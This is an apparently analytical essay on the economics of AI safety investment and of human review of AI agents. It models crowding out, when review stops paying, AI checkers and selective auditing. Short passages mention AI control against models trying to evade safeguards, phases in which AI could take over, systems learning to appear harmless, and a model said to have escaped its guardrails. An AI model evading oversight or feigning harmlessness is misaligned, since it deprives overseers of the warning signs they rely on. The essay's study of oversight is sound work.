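A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, explains why a company might respond to outside safety research by spending more on capability. Safety work protects a company's brand and prevents lawsuits and regulation, so a profit-seeking company funds it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on capability. If the company would have funded thirty units of safety work and outsiders publish ten, it funds only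 twenty and moves the money for the other ten to capability. A twenty-first unit would be the thirty-first overall and would earn less than the same money spent on capability. The company ends up with the same safety knowledge and a more capable system, which is more dangerous than the one it would have built if outsiders had done nothing.

The post's author thinks this last effect is small because companies' safety budgets are small, and that the larger loss is the outsiders' wasted effort. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher inside a company that would otherwise have hired someone else. The author still thinks such jobs can be useful, because someone who cares about catastrophic risk may refuse to hide a problem that a replacement would have hidden.

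How much outside safety research replaces company work depends on what companies would fund on their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the seller invests in safety to earn the higher fees. Competition among the buyers generally increases this investment. Outside research that makes a model more dependable for paying customers is therefore likely to replace work the seller would have done.

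Companies have much weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls on strangers, arrives late or is hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory research, because it has large upfront costs and much of its benefit spills over to others, so public grants remain essential. In both cases outside work adds to the total, because there is little company work for it to replace. The equilibrium post makes the same point about work on existential risk that does little for a company's commercial interests.

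### Fewer warning signs

Outside safety work can also fail even if no company would have done it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, awareness fades, and effort falls again. Research that prevents small failures may therefore reduce the safety effort those failures would have prompted.

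The post's main example is the Hugging Face breach. It argues that OpenAI's safety effort had not kept pace with the growing danger of its models, and that companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the breach. Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the breach as a case of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

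This evidence supports only half of the thermostat analogy. An alarming failure raised safety effort, but the post gives no example of a quiet period leading companies to reduce it. According to the post, the reaction can also be late, too weak or too strong. And people respond only to failures they can see, so if AI systems learned to appear harmless, there would be few warning signs and little safety effort, however dangerous the systems had become.

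The post divides AI development into three phases to work out when warning signs are worth having. In the first, AI systems could not take over the world even without special safeguards. In the second, they could do so unless developers use AI control, meaning safeguards designed to contain a model that is trying to get around them. In the third, they could take over despite those safeguards, and people are safe only if the systems have the right aims or accept correction. The author would hold back control measures in the first phase so that failures remain visible, and introduce them for the second, when a failure could be fatal.

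This plan's weak point is timing. Nobody knows when the first phase gives way to the second, and the author is unsure how long control measures take to set up. A company that waits for a clear warning may already be in the second phase. Failures in the first phase also hurt the people whose systems an AI breaks into. The author calls the harm from suppressing warning signs slight, since small early failures would prompt safety work that prevents larger ones.

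*AI Safety* gives a more extreme version of this argument, using the example of a rock climber's chalk. The chalk harms the climber if she is certain to fall, a higher fall is worse, and the chalk delays the fall until she is higher up. An AI safety measure is harmful in the same way if it postpones an inevitable failure until the system is more powerful. The argument doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour, but it does require failure to be certain, because the chalk could save the life of a climber who might reach the top.

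### Safety work that is hard to offset

Trammell suggests that people who want to make disaster as unlikely as possible work where developers will take a long time to respond with more capability. He also favours making systems safer at the level of capability developers were going to deploy anyway. For example, the developer with b = 1 and K = 2 has chosen c = 1 and a 0.61 chance of no disaster. A safeguard that works only up to c = 1 and raises that chance to 0.80 increases the developer's payoff there from 1.21 to 1.60. More capable systems are as dangerous as before and still give a payoff below 1.21, so the developer has no reason to deploy them.

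But crowding out is a reason for the opposite conclusion. Companies already put a lot of effort into the systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to replace their own. Work on much more capable systems, years from release, is less likely to duplicate what companies do but more likely to encourage them to build such systems. Trammell acknowledges this tension, and researchers have to judge which effect is stronger in each case.

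He would also prefer work that developers underrate, since they compensate for the improvement they perceive. In the extreme case an improvement would be kept secret, but a developer can hardly use a technique it doesn't know about. He also recommends work that doesn't directly make systems safer, such as model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how dangerous it is, and can correct a developer that underestimates the risk. A law can cap capability while safety research continues.

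The effect of such limits depends on what they hold fixed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that moves computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month rush to very advanced AI. Capability research keeps its share, so each new level of capability arrives when it otherwise would have, and the developer can't use the safety gain to go faster. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during that period. The best use of the reallocated computing power, which concentrates it early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These results depend on judgments about the danger and assume that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research.

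In Gan's earlier model of a ceiling on monthly risk, more productive safety research lets the company reach the most advanced systems sooner, while the permitted risk in any month stays the same. The company therefore uses its safety gains to move faster, with the regulator's approval, though it also spends fewer months exposed to the risk.

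## The case that human oversight pays for itself by raising reliability

Human oversight may need less outside enforcement than a ceiling on risk, because a reviewer who corrects an agent's mistakes also improves the work the customer receives. If customers pay for better work, review can earn more than it costs, and even a firm that doesn't care about safety will keep it.

### Oversight as a cost and as an input

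Many writers treat oversight purely as a cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can be expensive to establish and can undermine an agent's main attraction, working without supervision. On this view, review slows the firm down and protects only other people. A rival that skips review delivers sooner and at a lower price, so competition removes it.

The alternative is to count review as an input, like better materials. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) divides the cost of handling a case into three parts: a small cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a larger one for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error in a decision that nobody reviewed. If the penalty is zero, the cheapest policy is never to involve a person, which is the pure-cost view. As the penalty rises, it becomes cheaper to pass more decisions to people. The two views therefore differ only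 in how much they assume a firm loses when its agent makes a mistake.

Suppose an AI agent handles insurance claims for client companies and gets 5% of them wrong. Having a person review each claim costs $2 and corrects half of the errors, which raises reliability from 95% to 97.5%. If clients pay $1 more per claim for each percentage point of reliability, review brings in an extra $2.50 per claim, so the firm keeps doing it. A rival that drops review saves $2 per claim but has to charge $2.50 less.

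If clients cannot see reliability, they pay both firms the same. The firm that reviews is $2 worse off on every claim, so it either stops reviewing or loses its clients to cheaper rivals.

If the cost of review halves to $1, the firm still drops review when clients cannot see reliability, because doing so saves money. In that case, cheaper review helps only if the firm has some other reason to review, such as a safety budget of $1.50 a claim. If clients do pay for reliability, the lower cost raises the profit from review from $0.50 to $1.50, and a second check becomes worthwhile. The table assumes that each further reviewer catches half of the remaining errors.

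| Reviews per claim | Errors left | Extra paid by clients | Profit at $2 a review | Profit at $1 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 2.5% | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 1.25% | $3.75 | -$0.25 | $1.75 |
| 3 | 0.63% | $4.38 | -$1.63 | $1.38 |

At $2 the firm reviews each claim once, and at $1 it reviews each claim twice. The second review would be worth less in practice if reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

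The firm can also choose which claims to review. If the agent can identify the 20% of claims that contain 80% of its errors, the firm can review only that group. This costs an average of 40 cents per claim processed and lowers the error rate by two percentage points. The profit is $1.60 per claim, more than three times what the firm earns by reviewing every claim at a cost of $2 each.

The gain from review depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, and it shrinks as the agent improves. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the firm's reviewers caught errors at that rate, a $2 review would earn 68 cents.

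### Why a model provider might invest in safety

In the October 2026 paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy applies similar reasoning to a supply chain in which competing travel agencies all use one provider's AI model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, while the provider loses nothing directly. Safety investment here means collecting data and training the model to make fewer such errors, rather than checking its answers one by one.

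The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. The provider earns its return on the training through the access fee. If the training saves each of ten firms $3 in accident costs and bargaining splits the gain evenly, each firm pays $1.50 more for access, and the provider collects an extra $15 for training it did only once.

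The same split can lead the provider to do too little training. It would lose money on training that cost $20, even when the ten firms would be better off as a group if they paid for it. Each firm bargains alone, so nobody pools their payments.

The firms add to whatever the provider supplies until another unit of safety training would cost as much as it saves. If their target is 100 units in total, each extra unit from the provider crowds out one of theirs, and the total stays at 100 until the provider alone supplies more than that. A provider with enough customers may do so, because it earns a return from every firm, and the firms then do no safety training.

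Competition raises the firms' target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to invest. With five firms whose products score 0.5 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1, cutting its accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to a firm acting alone as it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit. If doubling the training data halves the accidents, each firm's target is about 53% higher than the one they would choose together.

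An extra rival does not always make the product safer. Going from two such firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting the cost of a sale. Total investment rises with the number of firms only once there are enough firms that the provider does all the investing. Making the products more alike also lowers the target at first, and raises it only when they are already close substitutes.

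Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, that no firm gains enough from access to the AI to drive out the others, and that safety training never makes the AI less useful. The results are similar but less tidy when the firms differ. Competition between providers would lower their fees without changing the investment. The model covers only errors smaller than catastrophes, whose frequency falls predictably as training data grows.

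Only part of this applies to human review. A provider does its training once for all firms, while a firm pays its reviewers for each claim. In both cases, though, firms want to avoid errors they would have to pay for.

### Verification as a production technology

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a larger claim for human checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They expect the cost of producing work with AI to fall towards the cost of computing, so that any firm can produce plausible work in bulk, while people who can tell whether the work is right remain scarce. Verification would then be "a primary production technology", and firms would compete on how much output they could guarantee. For example, a firm that handles 1,000 claims a day and verifies 30% can guarantee 300, while a rival that handles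 400 and verifies 90% can guarantee 360.

In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to show, divided by the expert's experience. Anyone can judge a generated picture in seconds, but a bad corporate strategy may take years to fail. A firm verifies a task only if this cost is below its verification budget, which depends on how much a failure would hurt the firm. Tools that reveal mistakes sooner lower the cost and bring more tasks within the budget, much as halving the price of review made a second check worthwhile.

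Verification also produces records that rivals cannot easily copy. General-purpose models will eventually learn most of what can be learned from finished contracts and computer code. Records of rejected work are harder to obtain, such as a lawyer's corrections to a draft, an engineer's reasons for blocking a release, and logs of near misses. Each review adds to these records and makes later reviews cheaper, so a firm with a long history can offer guarantees that a newcomer cannot afford. Catalini and colleagues expect established firms in finance, healthcare and aviation to benefit most because they have decades of recorded failures.

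This prediction comes from theory, and the same theory gives reasons to doubt it. Reviewers' corrections also train AI systems to do the reviewers' jobs. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would later have the experience to check it. And Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip verification wherever the losses from failure fall on others, so the advantage exists only where customers or courts make failure expensive for the firm.

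### The O-ring argument

Economists have another reason to think better machines could make good human work more valuable. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It assumes that every step of production has to go well for the product to be worth anything, so the product's value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together.

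Suppose a claim passes through five steps, and each goes right 90% of the time. The claim then comes out right 59% of the time. If AI raises four of the steps to 99% and a person still does the fifth at 90%, the claim comes out right 86% of the time. Training that person to reach 95% would add 3.3 percentage points with the weaker machines and 4.8 with the better ones. The economist David Autor applied Kremer's idea to automation in 2015. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), he argued that more reliable machines raise the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain".

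*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a second effect, which comes from the worker's limited time. An article in Alex Imas's newsletter, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how it works. A claims handler divides the day equally between reading documents and settling disputes, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. Once a machine reads the documents, the handler has twice as much time for disputes and settles them twice as well. Total output rises as long as the machine reads more than half as well as the handler did.

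In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans gives everyday examples of people using time they have saved to do their remaining work better. A lawyer freed from document review can take more care over strategy. The size of the effect depends on how much quality improves with extra time, and a reviewer with twice as much time is unlikely to catch twice as many errors.

A reviewer also differs slightly from a link in Kremer's sense, because she repairs the machine's step instead of doing her own. If each of the five steps is right 90% of the time, halving the errors in one of them raises the reliability of the whole by 3.3 percentage points, but if each is right 99% of the time, the gain is only about half a point. The O-ring argument therefore supports having people do or check what the machines still do badly, but gives little support to having them recheck what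 the machines do well.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because that step lies inside the chain. The pattern of AI use fits this prediction, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps beside it. Firms may therefore remove a person who reviews work midway through an automated process, even if that person reviews it better than AI would.

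Firms also have the strongest incentive to automate the last human step, which in many automated processes will be review. Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Gans himself warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

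### Errors that customers do not pay for

In the claims example, clients paid to avoid every error. But an insurer loses money when its agent overpays and may save money when the agent refuses a valid claim. Suppose three of the five percentage points of error are overpayments and two are wrongful refusals. Halving both kinds is worth only $1.50 to the insurer, so a $2 review is no longer worth buying. A $1 review would be worth buying, and it would protect claimants from some wrongful refusals as a side effect. They lose that protection if the firm tells its reviewers to look only for overpayments.

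When clients can't tell which firms review, even the errors that hurt clients may go uncorrected. Suppose half the firms review and clients pay all of them for the average reliability, which is 1.25 points above that of an unreviewed agent. Every firm receives the extra $1.25 whether or not it reviews, so a firm that reviews can save $2 by stopping. As firms stop, average reliability and the price both fall. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars with hidden defects, and Catalini and colleagues expect the market for AI agents' work to become one. Clients can protect themselves against common errors by checking a sample of the work. Among 1,000 claims, an unreviewed agent makes about 50 errors and a reviewed one about 25, a gap too large to be luck.

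Sampling doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose the agent makes an error that does $10 million of damage once in ten million claims. The expected damage is $1 a claim, so a review that halved the risk would be worth 50 cents a claim. But a firm with 100,000 claims a year would go a century, on average, between such errors, and its clients would never learn whether it was safer than its rivals. A firm with only $1 million to lose would also ignore nine-tenths of the damage, so it would value the review at 5 cents a claim.

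Catching routine errors might save enough money to pay for a human reviewer, but that reviewer may offer little protection against a rare disaster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared to step in during rare events.

### What liability, audits and insurance can change

Liability makes firms pay for errors that customers ignore. If a court makes the insurer pay $100 to each claimant it wrongly refuses, halving all errors is again worth $2.50, so the insurer resumes the $2 review. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change safety investment, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

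New liability has a less certain effect. It usually raises investment, but if safety work can do little to reduce the harm, liability mostly lowers profits, and every firm invests less. Tsoy also finds that counting the harm to consumers doesn't always justify more safety investment. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and the extra sales bring extra accidents. Courts also can't collect more than a firm owns, or charge it for harm that nobody can trace to it.

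Audits can make reliability visible. For a firm that handles 100,000 claims, auditing 1,000 of them at $2 each adds 2 cents to the cost of each claim. The auditor has to count the errors that reviewers miss, because the reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many there are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI coding agents, and their confidence stayed level across tasks while their success at finding defects varied widely.

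The effect of an audit also depends on whether it checks the AI provider or the firms using its AI. In Tsoy's model, making the provider supply 70 units of safety training instead of 40 leaves the total at 100 if the firms then cut their own from 60 to 30. A minimum standard for the firms' finished systems raises safety whenever it exceeds the 100 units they would have reached anyway. But if the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the AI, and safety then depends on the errors of whatever replaces it.

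Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular expense. To cover the $10 million disaster, an insurer would charge about $1 a claim without review, or 50 cents if review halves the risk. Reviewing saves the firm 50 cents a claim in premiums, even though it may never see a disaster. But if the premium is the same with or without review, the firm loses this incentive, and insurance creates moral hazard.

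Some insurers have begun to base cover for AI agents on evidence from testing. Catalini and colleagues report that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent in February 2026, after simulated attacks on it had given insurers an estimate of the risk. They argue that a wider market needs standard incident reports and records of what agents did, since insurers cannot price a risk from past losses alone when the technology changes so quickly. An insurer could also face many claims at once if firms that use the same AI model all suffer the same failure.

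Catalini and colleagues think private capital may be unable to insure against the most widespread harms from the most capable systems. A government could still require human review, but a firm whose customers don't value that review would have an incentive to buy the cheapest version that passes inspection.

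## The case that more reliable agents make human review unnecessary

Human review is useful because it catches errors, so it becomes less useful as AI agents make fewer of them. A person who reviews 200 pieces of work by an agent that is wrong 10% of the time has about 20 errors to find. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, there is about one error to find, and the review takes just as long. At some point a firm does better to let the agent work alone, and its customers may be no worse off.

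Review also slows work down. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, allows routine work without approval as long as it stays within declared limits. It warns that frequent or hurried approval requests make review worse. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), review capacity doesn't grow when a fleet of agents writes more code, so a firm that reviews all its code can deliver no more than its staff can read.

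### When a review stops being worth its cost

Let r be autonomous reliability, d the catch rate, L the firm's loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of one review, including any delay. A review prevents an expected loss of (1 - r) × d × L, so it is worth buying when:

(1 - r) × d × L > c

Suppose a bank uses an agent to settle customers' complaints. Each wrong decision costs the bank $500, reviewers catch and fix 60% of the errors, and each review costs $6. Review therefore saves money only if the agent is wrong more than 2% of the time, because 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6. The table shows what the bank spends to catch one error.

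| Agent's error rate | Reviews per error caught | Cost of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | $100 |
| 2% | 83 | $500 |
| 0.5% | 333 | $2,000 |

At 0.5%, the bank would be paying $2,000 to avoid a $500 loss. Slow or weak reviewing brings the end of review forward. If each wait for a reviewer costs another $3, review stops paying at 3% errors, and if reviewers catch only 30% of errors, it stops at 4%. (In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people checking an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.)

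A person can also do worse than the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) examines systems that hand some cases to a person and assumes the person gets a fixed share of them right. When that share drops from 90% to 80%, the average proportion of cases that need a person rises by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, no system that lets the agent handle any cases meets a reliability target above 77.5%. If an agent is right 95% of the time, passing an ordinary case to someone who is right 80% of the time does not improve reliability.

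### A better agent with worse results

When the agent's error rate is 2.1%, the bank reviews every decision, and 0.84% of decisions are still wrong when they reach customers. When the error rate falls to 1.9%, the bank stops reviewing, and customers receive more than twice as many wrong decisions as before. Without review, the agent's error rate would have to fall below 0.84% for customers to be better off than they were at the start.

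At a 1.9% error rate, a decision costs the bank $9.80 with review ($6 for the reviewer and $3.80 in expected losses) and $9.50 without it. Suppose each error also does $4,500 of external harm, for example to a customer who can't pay the rent. Dropping review then saves the bank 30 cents per decision but raises the expected external harm by $51.30, from $34.20 to $85.50.

If the bank had to count the whole $5,000, it would keep reviewing until errors fell to 0.2%. Errors would still jump from 0.08% to 0.2% when it stopped, but the $6 saved would cover the extra harm. The case for dropping review is therefore sound for a firm that bears the full loss from its errors. Other firms can save money by dropping review while it still prevents more harm than it costs, which in this example happens at error rates between 2% and 0.2%.

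Dropping review also means that reviewers' time no longer limits how much the agent is used. Suppose the bank's reviewers could handle 10,000 complaints a month, and 84 errors remained after review when the agent's error rate was 2.1%. Without review, the agent settles 100,000 complaints a month at a 1.9% error rate and makes 1,900 errors. To get back to 84, its error rate would have to fall to 0.084%.

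Whether this is a loss depends on who handled the other 90,000 complaints before. If staff settled them and got 3% wrong, the old total was 2,784 errors, and the unreviewed agent has cut it by almost a third. The two totals would be equal if staff got about 2% wrong. If nobody handled those complaints, the bank has added 1,816 errors and must weigh them against the value of 90,000 extra answers.

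### Doing becomes cheaper faster than checking

Catalini and colleagues expect growing pressure to drop human review because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the cost of automating equals the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling both cuts the cost to a quarter. Building more data centres doesn't by itself make verifying cheaper, because it doesn't give people more experience or make mistakes show sooner. The most experienced checkers may even become the most expensive per task if their wages rise faster than their speed.

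Suppose the agent's own work on a complaint once cost $8 and now costs $1, while a review still costs $6. The 2% threshold hasn't moved, but more work is now worth giving to the agent. Answering a minor query might be worth $5 to the bank, so it wouldn't pay $7 for a reviewed answer. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, an unreviewed answer costs $1 plus $2.50 in expected losses, leaving a profit of $1.50. The bank is therefore choosing between an unreviewed answer and no answer. Each unreviewed answer also carries $22.50 of expected external harm.

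Catalini and colleagues say that deploying unverified agents becomes "privately rational" in this sense. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They built their model to warn about too little verification. Even so, in the model, a firm spends less on verification when its agents are better aligned with what people want. It spends more when it faces more liability or deploys more agents.

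The argument is theoretical, and it is weakest where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which can be verified without knowing how the AI found them. Firms also show little sign yet of giving up human checks in general. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Those figures describe current practice, and the same firms may or may not keep these checks with better agents.

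### When the worker decides whether to check

A bank may require human review and still not get it, because the employee who is supposed to check can stop doing so. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. She weighs her chance of success against her effort. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the effort. In the basic model, her gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her skill or the AI's can switch her from one to the other.

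In their illustrative example, a better AI makes results worse. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more to her than failure, so she would lose 1.4 points on average by delegating the task without checking the result. Doing it herself takes effort worth only 1 point, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 points and saves the effort, so she delegates, and if she is a poor checker she doesn't check. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. Success is worth 26 points more to her employer than failure, so the employer loses 1.3 points and gets back 0.3, her net gain from delegating.

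This example assumes that nobody is careless or mistaken about the AI. If the worker overestimates it, unchecked delegation spreads further. Huang and colleagues find that when employers can observe checking, paying for it leads more workers to check and shrinks the range in which AI lowers quality. Making heavy delegation harder smooths the sudden switch but doesn't remove the loss of quality.

They also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician alone got every diagnosis right in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. Working with the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. Faster work with slightly worse results matches the pattern the model describes, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

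### Tasks with many steps

The bank's threshold treats each complaint as one decision, but agents increasingly do work with many steps, where errors compound as in the O-ring theory. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only about 90% of the time. A firm that judges agents by their reliability on single steps may stop reviewing far too early.

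In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya propose passing a step to a person if the company's records contain too few similar situations, if past practice in that situation varied too much to predict the next step, or if a lot of money is involved. They applied this rule to a company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded events. At one setting, 72.2% of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6% of whole cases could. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

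They then simulated an agent that learned from the earlier 80% of cases and handled the rest. Loosening the rule cut average human interventions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases completed correctly fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. The agent chose the most common next step, and a case counted as correct if it matched what the company had done, so a modern agent could do much better. A better agent would narrow the gap between steps and cases, but the gap would not close until nearly every step could run without a human.

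Mistakes can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per action when a share a of actions goes unreviewed:

T(a) = c(1 - a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is 0, the best policy is to review every action or none, as at the bank. If β is above 0, each further unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the last, and the best share to leave unreviewed is (c - h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1.

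With β = 1.5, a firm should review every action when h equals the cost of a review, two-thirds of actions when h is half that cost, about a fifth when h is 30% of it, and none when h is below 25% of it. The formula is a conceptual sketch with no data behind it, but it shows that the sudden jump in errors is not inevitable. A firm that bears the consequences of spreading errors would reduce review gradually as its agent improves.

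### Higher stakes

The threshold also moves if firms give better agents more important work. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products were mostly in areas where the output is quick to check, and that agents are now taking on longer tasks with more at stake. Suppose the bank's agent improves from 4% errors to 0.4%, and the bank moves it from complaints about fees to cases of suspected fraud, where each error costs $5,000. A review still prevents $12 of expected loss, so it is still worth its $6 cost.

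But a fraud case takes longer to check than a fee. If a review now costs $60, it no longer pays for itself, because the threshold is back at 2%, five times the agent's error rate. Higher stakes therefore keep review worthwhile only if the loss per error grows faster than the cost of checking. This is least likely for work whose mistakes take years to show, where an unnoticed error can also do the most damage. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* emphasises, some of an agent's errors are irreversible, so finding them later does not help.

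### Checking only some of the work

A firm that drops review completely also loses its measure of the agent's error rate, so it cannot tell whether dropping review was right. Tests before deployment are a poor substitute, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, and thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most firms.

A random sample can fill that gap. If the bank checks one decision in a hundred, it spends an average of 6 cents per decision. Over 100,000 decisions at a 1.9% error rate, reviewers would find about 11 errors. If the agent's error rate rose to 4%, they would find about 24. The sample prevents almost no errors, but the bank can use it to decide when to bring review back.

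Checking doubtful cases prevents more errors. If the bank's agent, like the claims agent earlier, can pick out the 20% of decisions that contain 80% of its errors, those decisions are wrong four times as often as the average decision. Reviewing them is then worth the cost until the overall error rate falls to 0.5%. When that rate is 1.9%, reviewing only those decisions leaves about 1% of all decisions wrong, compared with 1.9% with no review. However, the same ability gives the bank a reason to stop reviewing the other 80% much sooner, once the overall error rate drops below 8%.

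How much review an agent needs therefore depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system was better at signalling which answers were doubtful.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine the two kinds of check. The agent or a separate AI gives each decision a confidence score, and a person reviews every decision that scores below a cutoff and a small random share of those above it. An error found by a random check raises the cutoff sharply, because it stands for many that nobody saw, while an error found below the cutoff lowers it slightly. If the firm checks 5% of high-scoring decisions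 and is willing to miss 10% of all errors, the first kind of error moves the cutoff 170 times as far as the second.

Over many errors, this keeps the share that escapes review close to the firm's target, even if the scores are poor or the agent changes, though poor scores mean more reviewing. Gibbs and colleagues tried the method on 7,040 chatbot responses to unsafe requests, about 30% of which human raters had judged unsafe. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target. On a smaller set that included attacks designed to fool automated judges, the share slightly exceeded the target in two of the three versions they tested. A firm that picked decisions at random would have to review 90% of them to miss only 10% of the errors.

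The guarantee is weakest for agents that rarely make errors, which are the ones that seem not to need review. With 5% random checks and a typical step size of 0.05 for moving the cutoff, the share of errors missed can differ from the target by up to 40 divided by the number of errors. That is 4 percentage points after 1,000 errors, but 100 points after 40 errors, so the guarantee is meaningless at that stage. An agent that is wrong 0.1% of the time needs a million decisions to make 1,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits missed errors as a share of all decisions, which works when errors are rare. But a firm that sets this limit at 1% can meet it without any review if its agent is wrong 0.5% of the time.

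They also assume that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors they see, a firm that aims to miss 10% of errors will actually miss 46%.

### AI that checks AI

A firm can also replace its human reviewers with a second AI system, as Anthropic did for risky commands with auto mode. Suppose an AI checker costs the bank 10 cents per decision and catches half of the agent's errors. The checker saves more than it costs until the agent's error rate falls to 0.04%, so the bank would keep it long after dropping human review.

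The AI checker also makes human review harder to justify. Because it removes half of the errors, a $6 human review of what remains is worthwhile only if the agent's original error rate is above 4%, compared with 2% without the checker. At a 3% error rate, the bank would replace its human reviewers with the AI checker. Its cost per decision would drop from $12 to $7.60, but the share of wrong decisions reaching customers would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. Using both would reduce that share to 0.6%, at a cost of $9.10 per decision.

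The arithmetic depends on the bank knowing the checker's catch rate. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, especially if the two learned from similar data. Suppose the checker catches half of the errors in a standard test but only 20% of this agent's own mistakes. At a 3% error rate, 2.4% of decisions reach customers with an error, while the bank believes the figure is 1.5%. Human review would still be worth paying for at 2.4%, but the bank has dropped it because it relied on the lower figure. Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that this effect is large, but they don't measure it, and a checker built differently from the agent might share fewer of its weaknesses.

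Selective auditing is a way to use an AI checker without trusting it. In the test on unsafe responses, the confidence scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which judged each response eight times, and human ratings determined whether its judgments were right. If a checker misses the same errors as the agent, it gives high scores to bad decisions. The random human checks find some of them, and the cutoff rises so that people review more. The bank would need far fewer reviewers, but it would still need some, and they would have to be good at spotting errors that two AI systems had missed.

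## How the shape of the trade-off decides which way chosen safety moves

When safety takes fewer resources, a developer with a fixed safety budget adopts more safeguards, while the developer in Trammell's model takes more risk. These developers have different goals, but a developer whose goals stay the same can also choose either more safety or less, depending on which designs the research improves. Faster monitoring software mostly helps designs that rely on monitoring, a better chip helps careful and reckless designs alike, and a technique that makes an agent more productive only when nobody interrupts it helps reckless designs.

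### Which designs improve

Suppose a developer has no rivals and maximises s × p, where s is safety, measured as the chance of avoiding disaster, and p is performance. On the frontier p = f(s), it chooses the point where raising safety by another 1% would lower performance by 1%. Research then multiplies the performance attainable at each level of safety by h(s). If h(0.7) = 1.2, designs with a 70% chance of avoiding disaster now perform 20% better.

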